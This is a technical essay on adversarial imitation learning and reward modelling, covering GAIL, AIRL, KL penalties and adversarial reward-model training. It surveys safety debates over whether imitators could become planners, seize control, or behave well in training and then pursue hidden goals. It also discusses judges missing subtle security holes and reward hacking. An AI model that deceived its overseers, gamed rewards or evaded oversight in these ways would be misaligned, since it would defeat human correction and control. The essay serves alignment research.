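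In practice, long sequences are hard to judge as a whole. Fu and colleagues tried a judge that scored entire sequences of movements, but it overfitted. The policy trained with it scored 460.6 on a four-legged "ant", compared with 1,238.6 when the judge scored single steps. A judge built on a pretrained language model starts with far more knowledge than those small networks did. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) relies on that knowledge. Its critic reasons in writing before it decides which of two complete answers the expert wrote. Damani and colleagues point out that this critic entirely replaces a checking program.

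Conversations bring back some of the many-step problem. A user's next message depends on the last reply, so a policy that deviates slightly from the references may receive messages that the reference conversations never contained. Matching the references on each prompt therefore doesn't guarantee matching them over a whole conversation.

### A judge that outputs one half and still holds information

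At the optimum, GAIL's judge outputs 1/2 for every state and action, so Fu and colleagues call it "unsuitable as a reward". In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016), Finn, Christiano and colleagues note that GAIL's users discard the judge and keep only the policy. But they also describe a judge that retains what it has learned.

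Some policies can calculate the probability of their own output. A language model does it by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens. The judge then has no need to estimate π and can take it as given. In AIRL's notation, applied to whole answers, the judge is

D(y) = exp(f(y)) / (exp(f(y)) + π(y)),

where f is a trainable network. The best judge is still ρ/(ρ + π), so exp(f) must equal ρ and f must equal log ρ. This holds for every policy that could have produced the answers ρ gives, however good or bad it is. Finn and colleagues expected the independence to make training more stable. In the four-answer example, where people give the first three answers with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the values are these.

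| Quality of the answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D against the starting policy | 0.286 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| D when the policy matches the references | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | not determined |
| f, in both cases | −1.61 | −0.51 | −1.61 | −∞ |

The policy's reward is log(D/(1 − D)), which equals f − log π. The first term is high for answers that people often write, and the second subtracts the policy's log-probability of writing them. At equilibrium the two terms cancel, so the reward is zero for every human answer. D and the reward are therefore uninformative, but f still reflects how often people write each answer.

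f reflects only how often people write each answer. It gives the worst and the best human answer the same value because people write each of them one time in five. A policy trained only to raise f would always give the middling answer, because it is the most common. Barde and colleagues show how close f is to an ordinary imitator. In their method, the judge contains a complete trainable policy. Once the judge has learned to tell the expert from the learner, the researchers copy that policy out and use it as the next learner, without reinforcement learning. At the optimum, this policy reproduces the expert's distribution.

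Supervised fine-tuning could supply the same log-probabilities without adversarial training. Finn and colleagues accept this but argue that adversarial training can still help when the policy is too small to reproduce the whole distribution. A small model trained by direct prediction spreads its probability over everything people write, including the nonsense that lies in between. Adversarial training makes its output more realistic but less varied. That can improve a poor imitator, but it favours what people commonly write, so there is no particular reason for it to favour their best work.

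### When frequency can stand in for quality

Inverse reinforcement learning treats log ρ as a reward because it assumes that experts usually act almost optimally. In the maximum entropy version, which Finn and colleagues use, an action sequence becomes exponentially more likely as its quality rises. If this is true, log ρ equals quality up to scale and a constant, and a policy that maximises it will do better than an average expert, who sometimes makes mistakes.

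The assumption is reasonable for a skilled driver on a familiar road, but much less so for written answers. In the example, people would have to write the quality-2 answer more often than the quality-1 answer, and the quality-3 answer more often still. If there is an answer better than any that people write, the assumption is false.

With AIRL, the recovered reward can do more than support imitation. Fu and colleagues trained a judge while a simulated ant learned to run, then disabled and shrank two of its front legs and trained a new policy on the saved reward. The new policy turned the ant to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, a gait that no demonstration contained. It scored 130.3, whereas the policy GAIL had trained on the original ant scored −58.8 in the altered body. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5.

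The success depended on a restriction. Fu and colleagues allowed the saved reward to depend only on the state, such as where the ant was and how it was moving, and not on the action. They proved that a state-only reward can recover the true one, up to a constant, if the true reward also depends only on the state and the environment meets a technical condition. Without the restriction, f became the expert's log-probability of each action, and the saved reward mostly encouraged the old movements. (The restriction also had a cost: on the ordinary running task, the score fell from 1,839.8 to 891.9.)

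The same restriction is useless when a whole answer is one action. The only state is then the prompt, so a reward that depended only on the state would be equal for all answers to that prompt. The restriction might work better for a coding agent, since a judge could look at the finished program and ignore the edits that led to it. But the judge would then need to learn what people were trying to achieve from many different programs, so it would still be learning from what people usually produce.

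### A second force on the policy

*Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (Dai, Almahairi and colleagues, 2017) explains that the judge's scores are flat at equilibrium because the policy is trained on those scores alone.

Their solution adds a term K(π) to what the policy minimizes, where K is any smooth convex function of the policy's probabilities. The judge gives each answer a cost c(y) and trains to widen the gap between the policy's average cost and the references' average cost. The policy trains to lower its own average cost plus K(π). Dai and colleagues prove that the policy still ends up matching the references, while the judge's costs end up exactly canceling the effect of K on the policy. If K is the negative of the policy's entropy, the cost is −log ρ plus a constant. If K is half the sum of the squared probabilities, the cost is −ρ plus a constant.

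The superhuman answer gains nothing from this. The theorem allows an additional cost of zero or more for anything outside the reference distribution but doesn't specify its size. With the squared probabilities, the three human answers have costs of −0.2, −0.6 and −0.2, apart from the shared constant, and the superhuman answer has a cost of at least 0.

An experiment by Dai and colleagues shows what information such a judge keeps. They trained on handwritten 1s and ranked 1,000 images, half real and half generated. With the entropy term, the 100 top-ranked images all looked like the average 1, and those at the bottom were strongly tilted or had extreme line thickness. Judges trained without the term produced no such clear order. The ranking measured how typical each digit was, so an elegant but unusual 1 would probably have ranked near the bottom.

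### What a KL penalty leaves behind

Language-model training often has a second force already, the KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The formulas above are enough to derive its effect on an adversarially trained policy. Take a cross-entropy judge that is at its best after every step and a policy whose reward is log(D/(1 − D)). The reward for an answer is then

r(y) = log ρ(y) − log π(y).

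For any fixed scores r, the policy that maximises the average of r minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀) is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). Training can come to rest only where this best policy is also the one that the judge is scoring. Putting the expression for r into the exponent and taking logarithms gives

(1 + β) log π = log ρ + β log π₀ + constant,

and therefore

π ∝ ρ^(1/(1+β)) · π₀^(β/(1+β)).

This is a weighted geometric average of the references and the starting policy. With β = 1, the weights are equal, and the four answers get probabilities of about 0.349, 0.541, 0.110 and 0. The mean quality is 0.76, between the starting policy's 0.65 and the references' 1.0. With β = 0.1, it would be 0.96.

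The judge doesn't go flat in this case. Substituting the resting policy back into r gives

r(y) = β/(1 + β) · log(ρ(y)/π₀(y)) + constant.

The remaining differences between the scores are the residual reward. They are proportional to log(ρ/π₀), so an answer scores higher the more often people write it relative to the starting model. With β = 1, the three human answers score −0.56, 0.10 and 0.59, and the judge can still identify an answer's origin about 57 percent of the time.

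Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, show that the reference distribution ρ is the optimum for a fixed reward of log(ρ/π₀) with a KL penalty of weight 1. (Their references are the answers that raters preferred.) In the example, that reward is exactly the log-odds of the first judge, so freezing that judge would take the policy all the way to the references. If the judge keeps learning, its log-odds shrink as the policy approaches the references, while the penalty still pulls the policy toward π₀, so the policy stops short of them.

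The cost-gap judge of Dai and colleagues avoids the compromise. The KL penalty is a convex function of the policy, so it can serve as K. Their formula then gives a policy that matches the references and a judge whose residual reward is β · log(ρ/π₀). They also prove that a cross-entropy judge, or any other judge built on the same family of divergences, can't achieve both.

A penalty can also preserve some of the advantage of a policy that started better than its references. From the alternative start, with a mean quality of 1.95, training with β = 1 would bring the mean to 1.24, compared with 1.0 without a penalty. The superhuman answer still disappears, because its probability is a product in which one factor is zero. If the reward were the plain D instead of the log-odds, the same penalty would leave that answer at about 3 percent in the main example, down from 5.

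### Reusing the residual reward

The residual reward favours the human answers that the starting model lacked, so one could save it and train on it again. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that imitators are not generally meant to outperform their experts, but that reinforcement learning on a recovered reward can give similar or even superior performance.

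If a policy that already matches the references is trained on log(ρ/π₀) as a fixed reward, with a KL penalty of weight 1 for moving away from the references, its best distribution is the references multiplied by ρ/π₀, or ρ²/π₀. The residual reward at β = 1 is half as large, so it would need a penalty half as heavy for the same result. Weaker or stronger penalties lead to other policies of the form ρᵗ · π₀^(1−t), where t measures how far the policy has moved along the path from the starting model through the references and beyond.

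| Policy | Quality 0 | Quality 1 | Quality 2 | Quality 3 | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, t = 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Co-training with β = 1, t = ½ | 0.349 | 0.541 | 0.110 | 0 | 0.76 |
| References, t = 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Reuse, t = 2 | 0.045 | 0.506 | 0.449 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Further reuse, t = 3 | 0.007 | 0.295 | 0.698 | 0 | 1.69 |

At t = 2 the policy averages 1.40, well above the people it learned from, without anyone having rated an answer. So the average human answer is not a strict limit on what adversarial training can produce, provided that someone keeps the judge's residual reward and reuses it after that training ends. The best human answer is still a strict limit, since however large t becomes, the policy's mean only approaches 2.0 and it never gives the superhuman answer. Even if one reference in a thousand had quality 3, reusing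 the reward would make that answer rarer, because the starting model gave it one time in twenty, far more often than people do. At t = 2 its frequency would be about one in 90,000.

The step exaggerates whatever distinguishes people from the starting model. This improves the answers in the example only because people write better ones than the model does. People write worse answers than the alternative starting model, and from that start ρ²/π₀ gives the answers probabilities of 0.342, 0.615, 0.043 and 0. The mean quality is then 0.70, lower than both the references' 1.0 and the starting policy's 1.95.

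The same applies to individual habits. Suppose 10 percent of human answers contain a typing error, compared with 1 percent of the starting model's, and that errors are independent of the rest of the answer. Matching the references raises the policy's rate to 10 percent, and reuse at t = 2 raises it to 55 percent. A small step beyond the references improves average quality only if, among human answers, the ones that the starting model produces less often than people do tend to be better. That is plausible for a weak model learning from specialists, but it could easily be false for a strong model learning from hurried people, and the residual reward can't be used to check.

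One advantage of a ratio over a plain frequency is that it can be high even for very rare answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) studies rewards of this type, which compare a trained model's probability for an answer with the starting model's. It proves that such a reward can separate correct answers from incorrect ones even if the trained model hardly ever produces a correct one, because the probability of correct answers only has to grow by a constant factor. The paper's example is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which requires finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. If people solve a problem once in a million attempts and the starting model once in a hundred million, log(ρ/π₀) for the solution is 4.6, higher than for any answer in the table. However, a real judge would have to learn this ratio from almost no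 examples, and the model could exploit any errors in a frozen judge's estimates.

Some methods that appear to reuse adversarial rewards also rely on other information. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts AIRL to written reasoning, but its judge learns from more than origin labels. The policy's own reasoning counts as a positive example if it reaches the expert's final answer, and the negative examples include deliberately corrupted copies of the expert's reasoning. A correct solution can therefore earn a high score even in a style that no expert uses, whereas a judge trained only on origin labels would score it low.

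## The view that matching people is the right goal

Some researchers want a policy to match the human references. They worry less about mediocre answers than about a capable system doing something no person would do, which a faithful imitator shouldn't do. In *Against mimicry*, an Arbital post from the mid-2010s, Christiano calls such an imitator a copycat. It predicts what its user would do in a situation and does it. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". For example, it won't plot to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place.

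Despite its title, the post takes the idea seriously and answers three objections. The first is that people are never in the AI's situation, but a person could operate the machine by remote control, which gives the copycat something definite to predict. The second is that the person may be bad at the task, but another AI could help them demonstrate it. The third is that predicting people seems a roundabout way to solve their problems, but a predictor can use a planning algorithm to work out which plan a person would follow. Imitation was also a familiar goal at the time. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, notes that translation systems copy human translators and object recognition systems copy human labellers. Taylor et al. (2016) included robust human imitation among the eight topics of a research agenda.

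Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, extend the case to much more advanced systems. They note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and argue that very few would accept human extinction if they had such control. An AI that took control or let humanity die out would therefore be imitating people very badly, which an advanced imitator should not do. They contrast imitators with long-term planning agents trained to be as competent as possible, and they want regulators to treat the two differently.

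The first half of this argument is weaker. Perhaps no one has controlled humanity only because no one could, in which case history is a poor guide to what people would do with the ability. The claim that few would choose extinction is more convincing, but people who wouldn't choose extinction might still choose tyranny. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* warns that AIs with human-like drives and superhuman capabilities could be dangerous. Imitation therefore looks safest when the imitator has human abilities as well as human motives. On this view, the policy is safe partly because of the limit that the equilibrium proof places on it.

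### What it means if the judge can't tell

Cohen and Hutter have supervised learning in mind, but adversarial training seems to offer a more direct guarantee. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* suggests that the key property is that judges of a given type, with given information, can't distinguish the imitator from the actual human on a given distribution of situations. GANs provide something like this fairly directly. Suppose the person is corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, and the imitator isn't. Their actions would then differ, and the judge could tell. For example, if the imitator seized the AI laboratory by force, even a judge of modest ability would recognize that the person wouldn't have done so.

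The strength of this guarantee depends on how close the judge is to guessing. If half the answers come from people and half from the policy, the best possible judge is right with probability 1/2 + t/2. Here t is the total variation distance, the largest difference between how often the policy and people give any one kind of answer. If the best judge is right 51 percent of the time, t is 0.02, so how often the policy and people give any kind of answer differs by at most two percentage points.

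This is reassuring about everyday behaviour, but much less so about disasters. Once in every fifty attempts, the policy could give a disastrous answer that no person would give, and the best judge might still be right only 51 percent of the time. The best judge's accuracy would have to be no higher than 50.00005 percent to limit such answers to one in a million. The judge can penalise a disastrous answer only if it comes up in training, and a rare one may not.

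A real judge may also be weaker than the policy. Suppose the policy writes a program with a security hole too subtle for the judge to detect. The judge's accuracy stays at 50 percent, just as it would if the program were sound, so training neither encourages nor discourages the hole. Someone could train a new, stronger judge on the finished policy, as Arjovsky and Bottou did with image generators. That would reveal differences the first judge missed, but the new judge could miss some too.

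The commenter also points out that the judge doesn't see the imitator's internal states. It can't tell, for example, whether the imitator's apparently random choices come from random numbers it was given or from a hidden calculation. If they come from a hidden calculation, the imitator could in principle choose when to stop behaving like a person. A judge that could see the internal states and was at least as capable as the imitator might catch this, since noticing a harmful plan should be no harder than devising it. The post's author replied that he didn't expect anyone working to a deadline to have such an idealised judge.

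The guarantee also covers only the situations in which the judge compared the model's answers with the reference answers. An agent that works for months will reach situations that its own earlier actions created. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) presents the first formal results for an imitator whose environment never resets. It gives error bounds for finite time, whereas earlier results for general environments described only behaviour in the limit.

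### Whether an imitator could turn into a planner

David Krueger, in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), argues that imitation could produce a dangerous planner. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that learns to imitate them should learn something like planning too, though probably not the exact human version. The model might learn to plan without the limits on how far ahead people plan and how much they want. Krueger is unsure how much this matters, noting that small mistakes might be harmless and that designers could choose models that are unlikely to plan.

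Cohen replied, in the discussion of his post *Just Imitate Humans?*, that a good predictor would quickly reject the hypothesis that people are superhuman planners, because superhuman planners would have taken over the world and the people in the data haven't. Krueger called this a very good argument, but he was imagining a neural network, which might discover planning in general before it learned the limits on human planning, and might be dangerous in between. This period may matter little for a policy that only writes answers for a judge to score, since nobody acts on the answers until training is over. It would matter more for an agent that can send messages or run programs while it trains.

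Cohen and Hutter later answered Krueger and five other arguments. They object that a model would have to be oddly cumbersome to treat people as human planners in most contexts and as perfect planners in a few. The other arguments mostly involve some part of the imitator taking control of the whole:

- Yudkowsky argued that directing attention well requires a goal, namely accurate prediction, and that whatever pursues it might seize resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part of the program has never seen its choices affect anything beyond the computation. The simplest model of its situation is therefore one in which they can't.
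- He also argued that an imitator able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which would discover the usefulness of controlling people. They answer that a planner only outputs a plan. If it works out which emails would get a computer built, nothing happens until something sends them.
- Christiano suggested that a predictor might take seriously the idea that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data, with well-timed mistakes designed to influence our world. (He thinks this possibly correct, not likely.) Cohen and Hutter think it simpler to suppose that the data come straight from a world like the one those beings would be copying.
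- Gwern Branwen described an imitator that comes to believe it is continuing the origin story of a superintelligence. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human author of such a story wouldn't know how to take over the real world, so a faithful continuation wouldn't contain a working plan.
- Hubinger and colleagues described an agent that behaves well in training so that its weights stay the same, then pursues its own goals once people use it. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training such an agent would only be approving the output of the part that does the imitating. Training should therefore replace it with something that always says yes.

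They are least confident about the last reply, which depends on how the network is built, and say that it isn't conclusive. Some of the other replies may be weaker for a policy trained against a judge, because it learns from the scores of its own actions, while a predictor learns from recorded actions. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen first wrote that the generator in a GAN has an incentive to take over the world to shut off the discriminator. He then withdrew this claim for existing GANs, because the discriminator affects their generators only through weight updates, and the generators don't model its output as depending on the state of the world. He wasn't sure that future systems would also lack the incentive. A language model trained on scores for single answers has little reason to plan far ahead, but it is closer than a pure predictor to the agents that Cohen and Hutter fear.

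### When the closest imitation is failure

Christiano's main objection to the copycat is that a machine may be unable to match people exactly, which leaves it unclear what imitation means. *Against mimicry* gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 percent of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks but can knock them over just as the person does. Christiano observes that under many natural definitions of imitation, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time.

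The formulas for the best judge confirm this. The table treats fast stacking, slow stacking and failure as the only possible outcomes.

| What the robot does | Chance of doing the same as the person | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Best judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | 0.693 | 100% |
| Fails 5% of the time, otherwise stacks slowly | 0.25% | 0.659 | 97.5% |
| Always fails | 5% | 0.593 | 97.5% |

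The judge can tell each of the last two robots from the person with equal accuracy. But adversarial training minimises the divergence, which is lowest for the robot that never succeeds. The judge's scores also favour failure over slow stacking. Failure scores 0.048 even if the robot always fails, while slow stacking, which the person never does, scores 0 whenever the robot tries it.

Something similar could happen with text. Suppose a small model can't write a proof in a mathematician's compressed style but can write a correct one in long, plain steps. If mathematicians sometimes answer "I don't know", the model can copy that answer perfectly, and a judge trained to tell its answers from theirs would reward it for giving up instead of writing the correct proof.

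Cohen replies that an approximation of ideal prediction will learn everything people do that it is able to learn, and that wanting the robot to just solve the task is wanting safe AI in general. He accepts that an imitator with too little data or a poor approximation could fail in the way Christiano describes. But better prediction doesn't help a robot whose arm is too slow. The person never stacks slowly, so supervised training gives the robot no credit for slow stacking, and it would reduce its loss by failing more often. Christiano concludes that the copycat has no real guarantee of doing only what the user would do, and that such a guarantee isn't even desirable, because the best thing the robot can do is something the person never does. His fallback is to maximise either the outcome or a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour.

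### When the person adapts too

Christiano also proposed a way to make imitation work. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he adds a third player to the adversarial game. Hugh, a person, and Arthur, an AI, each attempt a task, and Eva, another AI, guesses whose attempt is whose. Arthur tries to look like Hugh, as in a GAN, but Hugh also tries to look like Arthur while still always completing the task. In the block example, Hugh would slow down to 10 seconds. Arthur could then match him by stacking the blocks properly, and Eva would be unable to tell their attempts apart.

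This game drops the assumption that the references stay fixed, because the reference distribution is Hugh's attempts, and these move towards what Arthur can do, whether or not that makes them better. Arthur ends up with what Christiano calls the intersection of his abilities and Hugh's. The intersection includes a task if Eva can't learn to divide the ways of doing it into two groups, one that Hugh can't learn to use and another that Arthur can't.

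The intersection of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities may be much weaker than either Hugh or Arthur. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, an agent limited to what both can do can't move at all, even though each of them can cross the room. Similarly, Hugh might write a good report from long experience, and Arthur might write an equally good one by comparing a thousand documents. If neither can work in the other's way and the difference shows in the text, they have no common way to write a good report. Arthur's other abilities don't help him, because using them would reveal that the report was his. In his comments on the posts, Cohen wrote that this seemed more like the worst of both worlds, or at least no better than plain imitation.

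The scheme also requires Hugh to be able to understand how Eva identifies him. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* illustrates this with a method from Abbeel and Ng (2004). Eva learns a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of each attempt, and a reinforcement learner searches for behaviour that she classifies as Hugh's. Suppose that Hugh plays a video game and sometimes collects a star, which Arthur can't learn to do. Eva may learn to classify anyone who collects a star as human. Arthur then keeps trying to collect stars he can't reach and may score very few points, even if he could have matched Hugh's score in other ways. Christiano suggests that Hugh look at Eva's weights, notice the large one for stars and stop collecting them. Eva then trains again, and Hugh adapts to what she has learned.

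On harder tasks, Hugh may need help to make his movements look less human, for example from an AI that carries out commands such as "move to point X". Eva also has to train against all of Arthur's earlier strategies, because if she trained only against his latest one, the two could keep cycling through the same strategies. Christiano notes that Abbeel and Ng's method never does better than the expert and copies every quirk that a linear classifier can measure.

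### What people give up by asking for a match

Human-level answers may satisfy someone who wants a system that won't surprise anyone, but they fall far short for someone who wants better medical advice than doctors now give, since a perfect match repeats doctors' mistakes too. Cohen has acknowledged this drawback in his own research. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that learns from a human mentor and asks for help less and less often. It concedes that an imitator could be expected to do the same, and says the agent's key value is that it could plausibly outperform some mentors by a wide margin. The paper proves only in a toy case that the agent surpasses its mentor, and otherwise relies on informal arguments.

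Imitators can also be useful without giving better answers than people. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen notes that they could think much faster than a person and run in very large numbers, and asks whether enough of them could stop anyone from building dangerous AI. Speed and numbers would help with work that people already know how to do, but they wouldn't make any single answer better than the references. A commenter on Krueger's post similarly remarked that an imitation might be very fast but wouldn't be "qualitatively super-intelligent".

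A compromise would be to start with an imitator and improve it a little with reinforcement learning, using a KL penalty to keep it close to human behaviour. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show that this penalty doesn't reliably control an advanced agent if the starting model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy rather than the trusted policy itself. The safety argument for imitation therefore doesn't automatically extend to a policy that training has pushed even slightly beyond imitation.

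Christiano doesn't expect imitation to be enough by itself either. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he says the scheme needs bootstrapping to get from the intersection to Arthur's full abilities and to very sophisticated behaviour. In bootstrapping, trained systems help to produce the next round of training. He argues that people demonstrating with AI help could take imitators far beyond human level, but this amounts to changing the references. He also expects bootstrapping to be subtler here than for systems that seek a person's approval, and is less certain how often it would work.

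## The view that the judge must be trained on quality, not origin

Other researchers want a policy to do better than its examples while still training it against a judge. On this view, the policy is limited because the judge's labels record only who wrote each answer. A judge that could recognize which differences from human answers were improvements could still compare the policy with people and let it surpass them. Syed and Schapire proved a version of this in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), seven years before the first GAN.

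### A game in which the learner can beat the expert

Syed and Schapire consider a learner that watches an expert without knowing what reward the expert's behaviour earns. The learner does know which features the reward depends on, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. The reward is a weighted sum of these features. Nobody knows the weights w, but the designers know that more of any feature never lowers the reward, so each weight is zero or positive. The weights add up to 1.

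Let μ(π) be the list of average feature values under policy π. (For behaviour that takes many steps, μ adds up the values over time and discounts later steps.) The learner picks a policy, and an opponent then picks the weights that make it look worst beside the expert. The value of the game is

v* = max_π min_w [ w · μ(π) − w · μ(expert) ].

The opponent plays the judge's role because it chooses the weights that are worst for the policy. A weighted average is never lower than its smallest term, so the opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the policy compares worst with the expert. Therefore, v* is the largest lead over the expert that the policy can achieve on every feature at once.

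If the learner can behave as the expert does, v* can't be negative, because copying the expert makes every difference zero whatever the weights. Syed and Schapire needed a longer proof because their learner chooses among random mixtures of deterministic policies, while the expert may act at random in other ways. They use von Neumann's minimax theorem, by which the value stays the same if the opponent chooses the weights first. Once the weights are fixed, the learner faces a known reward. Some deterministic policy is optimal for that reward, so it does at least as well as the expert.

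The value is positive if some attainable policy scores higher than the expert on every feature. That policy is better than the expert under any weights the designers allow, including the true ones. Suppose the features of a written answer are accuracy and clarity, the expert averages 0.7 on accuracy and 0.6 on clarity, and the policy can choose among the options below.

| Option | Accuracy | Clarity | Smallest lead over the expert | Distance from the expert |
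|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the expert | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Better on both | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.141 |
| Very accurate but dense | 0.95 | 0.58 | −0.02 | 0.251 |

The policy that is better than the expert on both accuracy and clarity wins the game with a margin of 0.1. The dense policy loses because readers might care only about clarity. If they cared nine times as much about accuracy as about clarity, the dense policy would score 0.913, compared with 0.79 for the winner and 0.69 for the expert. The learner gives up this possible gain to guarantee that it never does worse than the expert.

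A mixture of policies can also beat the expert on every feature when no single policy does. Suppose the expert averages 0.7 for accuracy and 0.6 for clarity, while one policy averages 0.9 and 0.5 and another averages 0.6 and 0.8. Each policy falls short of the expert on one feature, but a learner that uses each half the time averages 0.75 and 0.65, which is 0.05 above the expert on both. This is less attractive for written answers than the averages suggest, because each reader still gets an answer from only one of the two lopsided policies.

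### Why two-sided matching returns to the expert

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses a linear classifier whose weights can be positive or negative. The classifier and the learner take turns, as Eva and Arthur do, until the expert cannot outscore every policy found so far by more than a small number ε under any weights. The final mixture of policies has the average features closest to the expert's, so its value differs from the expert's by at most ε in either direction. Syed and Schapire point out that such a learner does almost as well as the expert but "also almost as badly".

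In the example, the policy that is better on both features is 0.141 away from the expert. An opponent that may use negative weights can give each feature a weight of −0.707, which turns the improvement into a lead of 0.141 for the expert. The learner removes this lead by going back to the expert's values of 0.7 and 0.6.

Syed and Schapire show that their game also turns into imitation if the designers add a negated copy of every feature. A gain of 0.1 in accuracy is then also a loss of 0.1 in "minus accuracy", so any departure from the expert counts against the learner on some feature, which forces the value of the game to zero. They recommend including both versions of a feature when the designers don't know whether it is good or bad. An origin judge treats every feature this way, since any difference from the references, good or bad, helps it identify the policy.

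Abbeel and Ng also describe a way to avoid exact matching. When their method stops, at least one of the policies it has tried is no more than ε worse than the expert, and some may be better. They suggest that a designer could test these policies and pick one that performs acceptably, in which case the designer would be supplying a quality label.

The one-sided game also removes the penalty on the superhuman answer in the four-answer example when the features are the shares of a policy's answers with quality of at least 1, at least 2 and at least 3.

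| Policy | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 | Smallest lead over the references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Main start, mean quality 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.3 |
| Alternative start, mean quality 1.95 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Always the superhuman answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The alternative start would fall to a mean of 1.0 against an origin judge. With a quality judge, it already scores above the references on every feature, and it can increase that lead by giving the superhuman answer more often. The references are still the same human answers, and the opponent still adapts to the policy. But training the judge on quality requires someone who can recognise an answer of quality 3.

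### What happened on a simulated road

Syed and Schapire start by weighting all features equally and train a policy for those weights. They then reduce the weights of features on which that policy compares well with the expert and train another policy. After repeating this for several rounds, they mix all the policies in equal shares. The number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

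They tested this in a simple driving game on a three-lane highway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove at top speed and didn't care about collisions, averaging 1.1 per second. A policy trained by Abbeel and Ng's method had the same collision rate. The one-sided policy also drove at top speed but had only 0.5 collisions per second. The theory did not guarantee this improvement, because no policy could exceed the expert's speed and v* was therefore zero. The improvement probably occurred because the weights shrink without ever reaching zero, so every policy in the mixture gave some weight to avoiding collisions.

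Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The matching method reproduced its 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second. The one-sided policy drove at medium speed, never hit a car and never left the road. Syed and Schapire got the same result when they gave the learner no expert and asked only for the best policy under the worst weights. The bad expert had therefore added almost nothing to the knowledge that collisions are bad.

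### Reward models trained on their own mistakes

Nobody has a short list of features that captures what makes an essay or a piece of advice good, where each feature is known to make the writing better or worse. A judge of written answers therefore has to learn quality from labels. Designers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, add an adversary that looks for answers the reward model overrates.

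The adversary is a separate policy whose reward is R₁ − λR₂, where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from a second reward model, and λ is about 10. It receives this reward only if R₁ is above the average score of the ordinary policy's answers to the same prompt. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 2 on both models gets 2 − 20 = −18, while one that scores 2 on the first and −3 on the second gets 2 + 30 = 32. The adversary therefore has little incentive to produce answers that both models score highly. Bukharin and colleagues pair each successful attack with a better-than-average answer from the ordinary policy and label the ordinary answer as preferred. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working.

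No person labels the new pairs, so the quality signal comes from the original human comparisons and from the second model's low score. Bukharin and colleagues also argue that unusual answers stray from the expert answers in the data and are therefore probably poor. This argument treats origin as a sign of quality and would also count against an unusually good answer. The second model's score is meant to distinguish good unusual answers from poor ones.

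This mostly worked for the answers that the adversary found. The gap between the two models' scores had almost no correlation with quality across ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 across the adversary's answers. Four annotators also compared ordinary answers with the adversary's answers for three leading reward models, without knowing which method had produced each answer. In 100, 83 and 79 percent of cases for the three models, the reward model scored the adversary's answer higher but the annotators preferred the ordinary one. The overrated answers included one that only repeated the prompt, one with gibberish in the middle and one without punctuation.

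With the hardened reward model, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking began. In a synthetic test, where a large reward model stood in for human judgement, the best quality they reached rose only slightly. Hardening seems mainly to protect what a policy can already gain from human comparisons, not to add a new source of quality. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it fails if all the reward models wrongly agree that an answer is good.

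### A critic that has to name a real fault

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an outside check instead of a second reward model. For each answer, a language model called the critic names a likely fault, such as a false claim in a biography or an input that makes a program fail. A validator then checks only that fault. The critic gets 1 if the fault is real and 0 if it isn't, and the policy gets the opposite score. Both models learn from these scores.

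An answer is fully correct if it meets every requirement c, and R(x, y, c) is 1 if answer y to prompt x meets requirement c and 0 if it doesn't. The lowest R over all requirements is therefore 1 for a faultless answer and 0 for any other. No one could check every requirement for a program, because the number of possible inputs has no limit. The critic takes over the search for the lowest R, and the game becomes

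max_π min_critic E[ R(x, y, c) ].

An ideal critic would find a real fault in any answer that had one. The policy could then avoid losing only by giving faultless answers, but it could write them in any style, because none of the requirements concern who wrote the answer.

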